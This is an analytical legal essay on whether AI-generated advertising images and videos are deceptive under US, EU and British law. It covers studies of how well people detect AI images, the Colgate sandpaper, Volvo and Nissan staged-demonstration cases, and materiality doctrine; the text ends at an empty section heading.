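Advertisers used to present many of their fantasies as drawings, cartoons or visibly artificial effects. Viewers could tell that a cartoon avalanche was not real without knowing anything about avalanches. A generated video can look like phone footage, so viewers have to judge from the content alone whether the event happened.

Realistic imagery makes little difference when an advertisement shows something impossible, because viewers know that even a perfectly realistic dragon is not real. It matters a great deal when the advertisement shows something physically possible that the product cannot do, such as a coat shedding a bucket of water or a suitcase surviving a fall from a roof. People's sense of what is possible also changes with technology. A toy dog that could pass for a living one would once have been an obvious fantasy, but the buyers WiggyDog addressed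 in 2026 had seen real robots walk.

An advertiser might reply that people can still recognise an AI-generated picture by its look, but several large experiments have tested this with very different results. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers to an online Microsoft quiz. The more than 12,500 participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't tell the difference*, the quiz used older generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that the figure was probably already too high because of newer generators.

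People did better in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), correctly identifying 76 per cent of AI images and 74 per cent of real photographs. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* puts the sample at more than 50,000 people and nearly 750,000 answers. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. This range matters more to advertising law than the average, because an advertiser can generate a hundred pictures and publish the most convincing one.

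People do worse when tested only on hard images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose 120 difficult cases that paired real photographs with Midjourney pictures. The 165 participants scored 54 per cent on average and improved little when they repeated the test.

The best evidence that people can detect AI-generated images comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, a mix of real photographs and images from two generators available in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Their average accuracy was 85.2 per cent. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports 80.4 per cent accuracy for the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9 per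 cent for the Imagen 3 ones. Human accuracy can be high, at least for faces that people examine one at a time.

Accuracy differed widely by age. Among people who used a phone, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or roughly 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. The decline was less than half as steep on computers. An advertiser that targets pensioners on their phones cannot rely on the overall average, because the advertisement may be judged by how pensioners react to it.

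Image generators have also improved since these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes two later systems, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, as producing more realistic scenes than their predecessors. None of the four experiments tested either system.

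These accuracy rates probably overstate how often people notice AI in ordinary advertisements. The participants knew some of the pictures were fake and were looking for them, but someone scrolling past an advertisement has no such prompt.

Viewers' accuracy in identifying AI-generated images also does not measure whether an advertisement deceives them. A viewer may mistake the mountain behind a coat for a real place without believing anything false about the coat. Another may notice that the picture is AI-generated but still expect the cloth to be as thick as it looks. Viewers' recognition that an image is AI-generated protects an advertiser only when it stops them from believing the claim.

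### If people stop believing pictures

Advertisers can argue more ambitiously that the public will learn to discount all advertising images. Some evidence supports this. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) reports that people recognised only 66.9 per cent of real photographs as real, so they already doubted many genuine pictures. Kim and Kim found that people with more exposure to AI scored better, and suggested that viewers may adjust their expectations as they see more of it. If everyone came to assume that advertisers invent their pictures, a generated avalanche would be no more deceptive than a cartoon one.

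The legal test is what reasonable viewers believe when they see the advertisement, so what they may believe in ten years is irrelevant. An advertiser who thinks public beliefs have already changed can try to prove it with a survey.

Judges have sometimes assumed such scepticism without a survey. In *On Puffery*, the Harvard advertising scholar Rebecca Tushnet argues that courts have no evidence that consumers ignore puffery, and that advertisers would hardly use it so much if it did not work. Her example is C&H Sugar, which the FTC ordered in 1977 not to call its sugar superior without proof. In 1995 the company persuaded the agency to relax the order because competitors were gaining an advantage from similar boasts. If C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery must have been affecting what people bought.

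Tushnet would drop exaggeration as a separate defence and ask what factual message, if any, a substantial number of people receive. When an insurer promises to save customers a million dollars, few expect a million, but many may expect a significant saving. Similarly, DirecTV's coloured blocks may have led viewers to conclude that basic cable looks somewhat worse than satellite, which was generally true of analogue cable.

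In her view, courts should reserve puffery for claims whose truth they cannot sensibly judge. Few product pictures would qualify, since a judge can usually compare the picture with the product. Her test goes further than current law, but it is the better guide for synthetic images because it does not depend on guessing how sceptical the public has become.

Buyers may also discount exaggeration too little. If an AI-generated image makes a coat look 50 per cent thicker than it is, and a wary buyer mentally takes off 20 per cent, the buyer still expects too much. A shop that publishes an accurate photograph loses sales because buyers mentally reduce the thickness of its coat too.

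### The dragon and the avalanche

Picture (a), the dragon wearing the coat, is lawful because nobody concludes from it that dragons exist, however realistic the image. The European Commission's guidelines on labelling AI-generated content likewise exclude plainly unrealistic scenes.

A shop that advertises a coat with an AI-generated dragon still has to check that the image shows the coat accurately. If the software has thickened the weave, the obvious fantasy of the dragon does not excuse the change. The dragon's behaviour can also convey a claim about the coat. If it breathes fire on the sleeve and the wool does not singe, some buyers may conclude that the coat resists flames well enough to wear near a campfire.

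Now suppose that the shop publishes a realistic video of an avalanche burying a woman in the coat. She digs herself out, brushes off the snow and walks away, warm and dry. Nothing in the scene is impossible, because people do survive avalanches, and the video looks like real footage. Whether it would mislead anyone depends on which message viewers take from it:

- **The coat will save your life in an avalanche.** Most people would not believe this of an ordinary wool coat. They might believe it of a mountain jacket, since some real ones contain reflectors that help rescuers find a buried skier.
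- **The coat is exceptionally warm, tough and waterproof.** Many people could believe this, even if they took the avalanche for an exaggeration. The shop would need evidence for it.

The shop could defend the first message as puffery if the story were obviously a joke, as Pepsi's was. For example, the woman might emerge holding a full cup of tea, or find a queue of yetis waiting to try on the coat. The defence is weak if the video looks like a sober news report. The FTC has demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims, and a customer who trusted the coat in the mountains could die. A European authority might be more willing to accept that the average consumer would recognise the scene as unreal, but only if that is the typical reaction.

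The second message is a problem even in the comic version. Viewers can tell from the yeti that the scene is invented, but the yeti gives them no reason to doubt that the coat is waterproof. If the coat soaks through in ordinary rain, either version of the video is probably deceptive.

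## Dramatizations and demonstrations

Most invented scenes in advertising mislead nobody. Actors play married couples, and a papier-mâché set stands in for a saloon. But a fake avalanche can mislead people about a coat. In a *dramatization*, the advertiser stages or simulates a scene to illustrate a claim, without offering it as proof. In a *demonstration*, the advertiser presents the scene as visible proof that the product does what the advertiser claims.

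Advertisers are largely free to dramatize a true claim, but a staged demonstration can be deceptive even if the claim is true. The main American authority on such demonstrations is FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co. (1965), which concerned a shaving cream commercial.

### Sandpaper made of plexiglass

In late 1959 Colgate-Palmolive advertised its Rapid Shave cream in three one-minute commercials on national television. In one, the football player Frank Gifford pulled off a sandpaper mask to reveal a heavy growth of whiskers. An announcer said that to "prove" the cream's moisturising power, "we put it right from the can onto this tough, dry sandpaper". A hand spread the cream on the sandpaper and immediately shaved a strip clean with a razor. The screen then split to show the hand shaving sandpaper on one side and Gifford shaving his face on the other.

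The surface was really plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on the television screens of the time, and it had to soak in the cream for about 80 minutes before a razor could shave it.

*In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (FTC, 1961) describes an abrasives expert who soaked heavy sandpaper for one to three minutes and failed to shave it. None of the coarse samples in evidence came truly clean, even after an hour. Colgate pointed out that the announcer said "apply … soak … and off in a stroke", and argued that "soak" conveyed to viewers that time had passed. The pauses around the word lasted no more than a second, and the commissioners did not get that impression even though they watched the commercials knowing how much depended on it.

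Colgate had therefore misrepresented how fast its cream worked, which it eventually conceded. The commissioners also held that the commercials would have been deceptive even if the cream had shaved sandpaper exactly as shown, because viewers believed they had watched it happen. The FTC official who first heard the case had dismissed it as little more than "harmless exaggeration or puffing". The commissioners replied that Colgate had made two false factual claims, that the cream shaved sandpaper and that viewers were watching it do so.

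### Why a true claim would not have helped

The FTC's first order against Colgate was so broad that an appeals court took it to forbid every simulated prop on television. The agency's lawyer had encouraged that reading by telling the judges that a celebrity who praised an iced tea while drinking something else would be deceiving the public. In 1963 the commissioners narrowed the order to tests, experiments and demonstrations that an advertiser presents as actual proof when an undisclosed prop means they are not. The appeals court rejected that version too, reasoning that there was no deceit as long as the picture accurately portrayed what the product could do.

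The dispute ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965), in which the majority sided with the FTC. It accepted the agency's finding that the commercials told viewers three things:

- Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper;
- somebody had carried out an experiment that confirmed this;
- the viewers were seeing that experiment for themselves.

To isolate the third message, which was clearly false, the justices assumed that the first two were true.

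Colgate and its advertising agency, Ted Bates & Company, argued that customers get everything they paid for if the cream does exactly what the commercial shows, and that they don't care how the studio produced the picture. This argument has some force, since a customer whose cream works as shown would have no complaint about it.

The justices rejected this argument because the FTC Act covers any false statement of fact that helps persuade people to buy, whether or not it concerns the product's qualities. They cited older cases in which sellers had exploited buyers' preferences about who made a product, but their closest comparison was with invented testimonials and certificates. A seller may not make up praise from a celebrity or approval from a laboratory, even for an excellent product, because buyers would wrongly think they had more than the seller's word to rely on. A faked demonstration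 misleads viewers in the same way, by making them think they have seen the proof themselves.

Colgate also compared its case to a seller copying a celebrity's genuine signed testimonial onto another material because the original paper does not show up well on camera. The majority saw no conflict with that example, because the celebrity really gave the testimonial and the copy merely conveys it. But Colgate offered viewers their own observation of an experiment as proof, when they had not observed one.

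The poor picture quality of television did not excuse Colgate. The majority wrote that if advertisers could not show simulated tests truthfully on television, it was the wrong medium for that kind of commercial. The FTC did not need a survey to conclude that the false proof would influence buyers.

Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, disagreed about the prop. He thought the law should consider whether the image on the screen was accurate, not what happened in the studio. At the time, a white towel looked grey on television and a blue one looked sparkling white. An advertiser could wash a white sheet in a rival's detergent on camera and leave viewers with the false impression that the detergent worked badly. Because a real test could mislead viewers in this way, Harlan saw nothing wrong with using a prop to show them an accurate image.

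Harlan had a point, because an accurate picture of a real result does buyers little harm. But viewers at home cannot tell whether the picture is accurate, and a demonstration is meant to persuade them that they do not have to take the seller's word. On Harlan's approach, they would unknowingly have relied on Colgate's word that the plexiglass behaved like sandpaper.

### Mashed potato and ice cream

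The appeals court had complained that it could not tell a forbidden prop from a harmless one. It asked how the shaving commercial differed from one that praised ice cream while showing a scoop of mashed potato. (Real ice cream is hard to photograph under hot studio lights.)

The U.S. Supreme Court saw a clear difference between using a prop to illustrate a claim and using it as proof. If happy actors eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream, the potato illustrates the advertiser's claim that the ice cream is good, and viewers are not using it to check that claim. The commercial becomes deceptive if the advertiser draws attention to the scoop and invites viewers, openly or by implication, to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, perhaps next to a rival product.

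Both commercials use the same undisclosed prop for the same product. The legal difference is whether the advertiser invites viewers to treat what they see as proof of the claim.

The FTC had made the same distinction in 1961. Television crews sometimes used heated red wine as coffee because it looked better on screen. The commissioners did not object to a steaming cup of wine in the background of a scene, but they did object to a close-up of it in a commercial claiming that the coffee's rich, dark appearance proved its quality. An announcer could wear a blue shirt that looked white on screen, but could not point to its whiteness to sell detergent. Faked "before" and "after" photographs of people who had used a slimming product would be deceptive even if the product really did help people lose weight.

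### The reinforced Volvo

In October 1990 Volvo broadcast a commercial in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed every one except a Volvo estate. Baue, in *Volvo Cars of North America*, quotes the voice-over, which dated the car-crushing exhibition June 12, 1990, and repeated the truck driver's complaint that the Volvo "just wouldn't give". The director filmed the scene to look grainy and realistic.

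The exhibition was staged for the camera in Austin, Texas. Time's *Advertising* reported that the truck at first crushed a Volvo too, and that the crew then welded steel posts into the Volvos. The crew had also weakened the rival cars. Some of the 400 hired spectators were angry at what they saw, and the state investigated. Volvo withdrew the commercial, apologised in newspaper advertisements and agreed to pay Texas $316,000.

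In August 1991 Volvo and its agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves, each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle with the FTC, without admitting guilt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* (1991), the FTC had never before required an advertising agency to pay for a deceptive advertisement.

Volvo described the commercial as a dramatization of a real event in 1988 (Deseret News, *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in*, 1990). But the company had given viewers a date, a named driver and a cheering crowd, so they had good reason to think they were watching a real test. The Texas attorney general said that even a "dramatization" label would not have made the commercial acceptable. That seems right, because a viewer who knew the scene was staged could still have believed that an ordinary Volvo would survive the truck. Weakening the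 rival cars would also have made the comparison false even if the Volvo had needed no reinforcement.

Volvo returned to television soon afterwards with a commercial in which one of its cars hit a metal wall and another car then rammed it from behind. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* reported that the company, its new agency and the production company took "extraordinary precautions" to keep the filming honest.

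### The truck on the dune

Nissan's 30-second "Hill Climb" commercial is a closer parallel to generated video because it looked like footage a bystander had shot on a phone. In it, a Nissan Frontier pickup truck speeds up behind a dune buggy stuck on a steep sand hill and pushes it over the top while amazed onlookers shout. According to the FTC's 2014 complaint, *In the Matter of Nissan North America, Inc.*, the truck could not have pushed the buggy to the top. Cables dragged both vehicles up the dune, and the makers had made the slope look significantly steeper than it was.

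The commercial's phone-style filming and astonished onlookers were enough to suggest that viewers were seeing a real event, even though, unlike the shaving-cream announcer, nobody in it promised to prove anything.

Autoblog (2014) noted that other commercials in the series showed the Frontier snowboarding and saving an airliner from a crash landing. The FTC objected only to "Hill Climb". Few people would believe that a pickup could rescue an airliner, but many might believe it could push a buggy up a hill, and some buy pickups for that kind of work.

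The commercial did carry the notice "Fictionalization. Do not attempt.", in small white letters against the sand, but only for the first three seconds, before the truck arrived. The FTC considered this ineffective and also doubted that viewers would understand "fictionalization", which could also describe a television drama based on real events. Nissan was blunter in a later commercial that showed its Rogue jumping onto a moving train. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Nissan ad deceptive, FTC says* (2014), its notices called the scene a fantasy and stated that "cars can't jump on trains".

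Next TV's *Nissan Agrees Not To Keep On Truckin* reported that Nissan and its agency, TBWA Worldwide, settled without paying anything. The settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting any material quality or feature of a pickup truck through a test, experiment or demonstration, though they may still use special effects that do not do this. When the FTC announced the settlement, the maximum civil penalty for each later violation was $16,000. The order against Nissan lasts until at least May 2034 and requires the company to keep all unedited footage from demonstrations in its advertisements for five years after each advertisement last runs.

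### When software can pass any test

Bates needed plexiglass to fake its test, Volvo's crew needed steel posts, and Nissan's needed cables. With a video generator, an advertiser can make any product appear to pass any test by typing a sentence. A generated clip of water on a coat looks like footage, but the software created both the water and the coat. The clip is therefore no evidence of how the real coat behaves, even if the real coat would behave in the same way.

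Under the 1965 ruling, an advertiser may not present such a clip as a demonstration without telling viewers what they are seeing. It can still use the software lawfully in several ways, provided that it has evidence for any claim the picture conveys:

- It can generate people enjoying the product, like the actors with their mashed potato.
- It can generate an explanatory animation, such as a cutaway of the layers in a raincoat, that viewers will recognise as a diagram.
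- It can film a real test and generate new surroundings, if the changes do not affect the result or make the test look harder than it was.
- It can generate a reconstruction of a real test and clearly present it as a reconstruction.

A generated scene passed off as footage can be deceptive even if it accurately reproduces a real test result. Suppose a luggage company drops a suitcase from a roof ten times without filming it, and the suitcase survives every time. The company then generates a realistic video of one of the drops. If it lets viewers think they are watching the actual drop, the video is deceptive under the Supreme Court's 1965 Colgate ruling. As the justices assumed in that case, the product can do what the ad shows and a test has confirmed it, but viewers have not seen that test. If the company clearly tells viewers that the video is a computer-generated reconstruction, they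 know they are relying on the company's word that the suitcase survived, and that claim is true.

Like Colgate, the company would be leading viewers to think they had seen a test for themselves when they had not. Comparing its video to the copied testimonial would therefore be a weak defense, even though a genuine result lies behind both. The comparison works better for real footage that the company has brightened or sharpened with software, because viewers are still watching the real test, as long as the software has not altered anything they use to judge the product.

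The FTC is less likely to pursue an accurate reconstruction than a false one. Its order against Nissan is narrower than its order against Colgate, covering only demonstrations that misrepresent the truck itself. When the FTC explained the Colgate shaving-cream case to businesses in 2014, it described a cream that could not do what the commercial showed, and left out the ruling that the commercial would have been deceptive even if the cream had worked. That ruling still stands, so an advertiser that ignores it is relying on the FTC not to enforce it.

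The company would also have trouble proving that its reconstruction was accurate. An AI generator can easily get the height of a fall or the force of an impact wrong, and the obvious way to check is to compare its output with a recording of the real test. An advertiser with a recording good enough for that could usually publish it instead.

The National Advertising Division recently reviewed a video that Google made to show what its AI system Gemini could do. The video carried a notice that read "sequences shortened throughout". According to Advertising Week's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, the division suggested that this notice did not stop viewers from concluding that Gemini could perform as shown when it could not. Google unlisted the video, which removed it from search results. Cutting out pauses is ordinary editing in most commercials, but people judge an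 AI system partly by how quickly it responds, just as Colgate's viewers judged its shaving cream by how quickly it worked.

The other matter concerned before-and-after pictures from a skincare company, Pretty Boy. Wolin and Desai (2026) report in *No Substitute for Substance* that the division found the company's evidence insufficient to support the claims the pictures conveyed. A generated "after" picture would be worse, because it is the kind of faked photograph the FTC warned about in 1961.

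### The coat in the rain

Picture (d) is a generated video of water running off the coat. If the coat is not waterproof, the video is deceptive whether viewers take it as a demonstration or a dramatization, because it gives them a false belief about the coat itself. Even Harlan's approach would not protect the shop, since the image on the screen is inaccurate. An "AI-generated" notice would not correct the false belief, and the law firm Wiggin draws a similar lesson from the British ruling on the robot dog.

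The shop might argue that wool sheds light rain for a while. That could justify a video of a short walk in drizzle, but not a downpour. Nor could the shop rely on one unusually good coat, since Clorox lost a case because it had presented an unusual result as normal.

If the coat is waterproof and the shop has test results to prove it, whether the video is lawful depends on how the shop presents it. A video of a woman walking home through heavy rain, with drops rolling off her shoulders and the caption "Waterproof wool", is a dramatization. It is lawful because viewers are relying on the shop's claim that the coat is waterproof, and that claim is true.

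A shop selling a waterproof coat could use AI to generate what looks like shaky phone footage of someone emptying a bucket over it, with a gasp from a bystander and the caption "See for yourself". Viewers would think they were watching a real test when none took place. In the United States, that is probably deceptive for the same reason Colgate's commercials were, even though the coat is waterproof.

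The result is less certain in Europe. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading people about the results of tests carried out on a product, and the shop's results are genuine. An authority would have to object instead to the false impression that viewers had seen the test themselves, and show that the average consumer would probably have decided differently without that impression. That would be difficult if the coat performs as the video suggests. A shop that sells in both markets would be safer filming a real bucket of water and a real coat, since the coat would pass the test.

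## Which false impressions are material

If a shop fakes a bucket test for a coat that really is waterproof, it misleads viewers only about the test. Whether this is unlawful depends on whether the false impression is material, meaning likely to affect what viewers do. An image that makes a product look better than it is usually meets this requirement easily. The difficult case is an image that shows the product accurately and misleads viewers only about how it was made.

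### What the FTC presumes

The FTC does not prove from scratch that buyers care about each false claim. It presumes that the following are material:

- express claims, because a company would hardly pay to publish a statement that it thought nobody cared about;
- implied claims that the seller intended to make;
- omissions, if the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information to judge the product;
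- claims that significantly involve health, safety or similar concerns;
- depending on the facts, claims about the product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost.

Claims about quality, durability and performance are also likely to be material. An agency lawyer who objects to a picture that shows a fabric's weave as thicker than it is, or a dish with prawns it does not contain, can therefore focus on showing that viewers would take the false message from the picture.

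An advertiser can try to rebut a presumption of materiality with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need proof that consumers would think the claim important, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony or a price difference. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, whose pain-relieving ingredient was ordinary aspirin, the commissioners approved an example of price evidence. If Anacin had cost much more than plain aspirin, the difference would have suggested that buyers were paying for the special ingredient they thought it contained.

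### Calcium and back pain

Kraft's advertisements implied that a cheese slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the company argued that this claim was immaterial even if it had made it, but the Seventh Circuit set out evidence to the contrary. In Kraft's own surveys, 71 per cent of respondents rated calcium an extremely or very important factor in their decision to buy the slices. Kraft had also kept running the advertisements after warnings from the ABC television network, its own advertising agency, a consumer group and two public authorities. One senior executive recommended keeping the wording because it had helped the business grow for the first time in four years.

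Kraft replied that the surveys proved only that calcium mattered to buyers. It argued that the FTC had to show that buyers would have acted differently if they had known that a slice contained 70 per cent of the milk's calcium instead of all of it. When Kraft asked buyers, only 1.7 per cent said they would stop buying.

The judges were not persuaded. They thought it reasonable to infer that exaggerating something buyers valued would affect what they bought, and expert witnesses had agreed that consumers would prefer the slice with more calcium. Kraft's survey question was also narrow, since a shopper might keep buying the slices but buy fewer of them, or refuse to pay their premium of roughly 40 per cent over imitation slices.

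The commissioners had found a second false claim, that Kraft's slices contained more calcium than most imitations. They presumed this claim was material because internal documents showed that Kraft had designed the advertisements to convey it. The rise in sales during the campaign supported the presumption.

Weak sales do not help an advertiser much either. In *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000), another federal appeals court reviewed eight years of advertising for Doan's back-pain pills. The advertisements accurately said that Doan's treated back pain and contained an ingredient that other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. Together, these statements implied that Doan's worked better than the others, but there was no evidence that it did.

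The FTC could have relied on its presumptions of materiality, since the claim was intentional and concerned health and efficacy. But because Novartis had submitted evidence, the commissioners reviewed the whole record, including market studies and both sides' expert opinions, and found that it confirmed the presumption. Novartis's main objection was that Doan's had gained little or no market share. The court answered that a claim can be material even if the advertising fails. The company also had to state in its future advertisements that there was no evidence Doan's was more effective than its rivals for back pain.

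Some economists think that the FTC finds materiality too readily. In *Why wonder bread lost no dough*, Higgins and McChesney examined a case in which the advertiser's share value did not suffer when the FTC announced an investigation and a settlement together. They explain this by arguing that many of the messages the agency challenges do not matter to consumers. Share prices are a crude test, because a claim can sway thousands of shoppers without noticeably changing what a large company is worth. But the criticism is stronger when the false impression concerns only how a picture was made, because neither the presumption of materiality for health claims nor the one for claims about central characteristics clearly applies.

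### When a competitor sues

Under the Lanham Act, a competitor must also show that a false claim was material, and American courts disagree about whether proving the claim literally false is enough to do so. The Fifth Circuit ruled against Pizza Hut because it had not proved materiality, but added that a competitor who proves a statement literally false does not need evidence of its impact on consumers.

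The Second Circuit does not presume that a literally false claim is material. In *Apotex v. Acorda* (2016), it considered a brochure for a muscle spasticity drug in which the maker, Acorda, had printed figures for the drug's peak concentration over a graph of its average concentration. The judges accepted that a jury could find the combination literally false, but Apotex, a rival, still lost. Literal falsity allows a court to presume that people were deceived, but the rival must separately show that the deception was likely to influence purchases. Apotex could show only that Acorda's advertising in general had increased sales. The FTC had been allowed to draw an inference from rising sales in the Kraft case, so a private competitor may need better evidence than the agency does. The Eleventh Circuit also requires proof of materiality for literal falsehoods, as it held in a 2002 dispute between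 Johnson & Johnson and 1-800 Contacts.

The disagreement makes little difference for many product pictures. According to the litigation consultancy IMS, judges may presume materiality when a false statement concerns an inherent quality of the goods. The First Circuit applied that presumption in *Cashmere & Camel Hair Manufacturers Institute v. Saks Fifth Avenue* (2002) to garments whose labels overstated their cashmere content. A coat maker suing over an AI-generated picture that made a coat's wool look thicker than it was could rely on the same reasoning.

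A competitor who objected only to the use of AI would also have to show that the false impression concerned the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods, services or commercial activities, as the statute requires. Nyarady and Parker (2025), in *Crocs' Cert Petition Sparks Lanham Act Circuit Split*, explain that three federal appeals courts, including those for New York and California, exclude intangible matters such as who designed a product. Two others have allowed claims about such matters, including one against the shoe company Crocs for calling its foam "patented" when it was not. The Supreme Court declined to hear Crocs's appeal in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Justices Reject Case Over Crocs' False Use of Word 'Patented'* (2025)), and Miller Canfield's *Patented, Proprietary, or Problematic* warns that liability will therefore depend on where the competitor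 sues. If a false statement about who designed a shoe falls outside the statute in New York, a false impression about who made the shoe's picture probably does too. The competitor's best reply would be that producing advertisements is one of the company's "commercial activities".

### The European test

To show that a practice would change the average consumer's transactional decision, a European or British authority has to compare what consumers would do with and without the false impression. Kraft wanted the FTC to make a similar comparison.

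However, the decision can be as small as clicking on a link or continuing to browse, according to the European Commission's guidance on the directive. A generated picture that only persuades people to open a shop's website could meet the test, even if they see accurate photographs there before they buy.

Some practices are unlawful without any such comparison, because the directive and the British act each list practices that are always unfair. One of these practices is falsely claiming to be about to stop trading, as the seller of Henry's Boots did. Neither list includes using AI to make a picture.

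Not disclosing the use of AI is easier to defend. Under the directive, an omission is misleading only if the average consumer needs the missing information to make an informed decision and its absence is likely to change that decision. In Britain, an advertisement that gives a product's characteristics and price must also include certain listed information, and leaving any of it out is unfair whatever the effect. The list includes the trader's identity but not how the trader made the pictures.

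EU law also treats information as material if another EU rule requires it in advertising. A lawyer could argue that the labelling duty in the EU's AI Act is such a rule, although that duty is not specific to advertising. Even if the argument succeeded, an enforcement authority would have to show that leaving out the label was likely to affect a consumer's decision.

### The case for treating AI origin as material

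If viewers mistake a generated picture for a photograph, but it shows the product accurately in every detail, an argument that the advertiser has deceived them can start from three US Supreme Court decisions.

1. Buyers do not have to justify their preferences. The Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co* (1934) concerned Pacific coast companies that sold a yellow pine as "California white pine". True white pine lasted longer and cost more. Justice Cardozo wrote that the name would have been wrong even if the two woods had been equally good, because the public is entitled to what it chooses, even when the choice is "dictated by caprice or by fashion or perhaps by ignorance".
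2. A preference can concern something that leaves no trace in the product. The companies in the Supreme Court's *FTC v. Royal Milling Co* (1933) called themselves milling companies, but they only blended flour that others had ground. The justices held that customers who preferred flour from a real miller had a right to it, and that "an exactly similar article" from someone else would not satisfy that right.
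3. A preference need not concern the product at all. In the Colgate case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the wish to see proof the same protection as the preference for a particular manufacturer. A seller may regard either as an "annoying or irrational habit of the buying public", but may not use a falsehood to overcome it.
4. Some buyers prefer advertisements that show real people, places and things. In 2024 the soap brand Dove promised never to use AI in place of real people in its advertising. If companies promote what they think customers care about, as the FTC assumes, the promise is evidence that at least one company thinks customers care about this.

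An advertiser who lets people mistake a generated picture for a photograph is therefore using a false impression to overcome their preference for real photographs. On this view, the picture's accuracy is not a defence, just as the quality of the pine would not have been.

The first two steps are settled law. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, and cites an authoritative legal treatise for the point that ordinary people attach importance to "more-or-less sentimental considerations". The fourth step is a question of fact, and experiments on how buyers react to AI-made advertising can help answer it. People may say they dislike AI pictures and still buy the advertised product, just as many people dislike long advertisements and still buy what they see in them.

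### The case against

In all three decisions, the seller conveyed something false beyond the appearance of a picture. The lumber companies used the wrong name for their wood, the flour companies called themselves millers, and Colgate told viewers they were watching a test. Colgate objected that the earlier cases were about products, not how an advertiser communicates. The justices replied that Colgate's case was "not concerned with a mode of communication" either, but with a false claim to offer proof. An accurate picture of a coat, made with software and not presented as evidence, is much closer to the mashed potato the justices allowed than to the fake sandpaper.

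The two older cases also come from a time when the law protected competitors more directly than consumers. Consumer Protection Law Developments' *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* explains that Congress did not prohibit deceptive practices as such until 1938. Before then, the FTC had to show an effect on competition. In the lumber case, dishonest names diverted orders from dealers who sold real white pine. A shop that pays a photographer loses customers to a shop that uses AI only if customers prefer photographs and do not know which shop uses them.

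Advertising images were artificial long before generative AI. Photographers light a room to look like morning, and stylists pin a dress to fit. By 2014, about three quarters of IKEA's pictures of single products on a white background were computer renderings. Most people who bought a bookcase from one of those pictures presumably got what they expected. An advocate of disclosure has to explain why a picture made from a written instruction is different from one made with modelling software. One possible answer is that a rendering starts from the manufacturer's measurements while a generator may guess, but that is a concern about accuracy, and this argument assumes the picture is accurate.

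The last objection is that the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even if the missing information would have been useful. An omission is deceptive only when it leaves people with a false belief, so somebody has to show that viewers assume they are looking at a photograph, just as the FTC needed evidence of what buyers assumed about the Alaskan crafts.

American courts have held sellers liable for not disclosing that goods were reprocessed, even when the goods were as good as new, because buyers assumed they were new. The FTC took a similar view of a dealer that sold nearly new cars at close to full price without revealing how earlier drivers had used them. If most viewers still assume that a realistic picture came from a camera, an advertiser that doesn't disclose that a picture was generated could mislead them in the same way. That assumption probably varies by product and will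 weaken as generated pictures become more common.

A false belief is not material unless it affects the buyer's choice. In *Indiana Quartered Oak Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1928), a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against sellers of "Philippine mahogany", which botanists did not regard as mahogany. Judge Swan agreed only reluctantly, remarking that the buying public "knows little, and cares less" about the botany. Buyers may likewise be wrong about how a shop made the picture of its kettle, and not care.

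Under current American law, the better argument is that an accurate AI-generated picture is not materially deceptive if the advertiser publishes it without comment. The three Supreme Court decisions don't rule out a different result, but the FTC would probably need a survey showing that viewers believed the picture was a photograph and that the truth would have changed their choice. In Europe, where the authority must consider the typical reaction of the average consumer, the evidence would have to be even stronger.

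### "No AI used"

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, including a false "no AI used" label beside a generated picture. The advertiser could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to explain why it printed the words if it thought buyers didn't care. "Real customers" beside invented faces is also an express claim, and it gives buyers a false reason to trust the praise attributed to them.

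An advertiser might imply that a generated image is a real photograph by crediting a photographer who does not exist or adding the caption "shot on location in Iceland". The FTC would first have to find that viewers took that claim from the advertisement, but if the advertiser intended it, the agency could presume that it was material. The advertiser's prompts to the image generator may be evidence of intent, as internal documents were in the Kraft case. A prompt for "a blurry phone snapshot, so that people think a customer took it" would be strong evidence, while one for "soft evening light" would prove little.

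An earlier promise can also make silence misleading. If a clothing brand has announced that it never uses AI-generated models, its customers have good reason to believe that the woman in its next advertisement is real. If she is AI-generated, the brand can deceive them without repeating the promise in the advertisement.

### A model, a workshop and a beach

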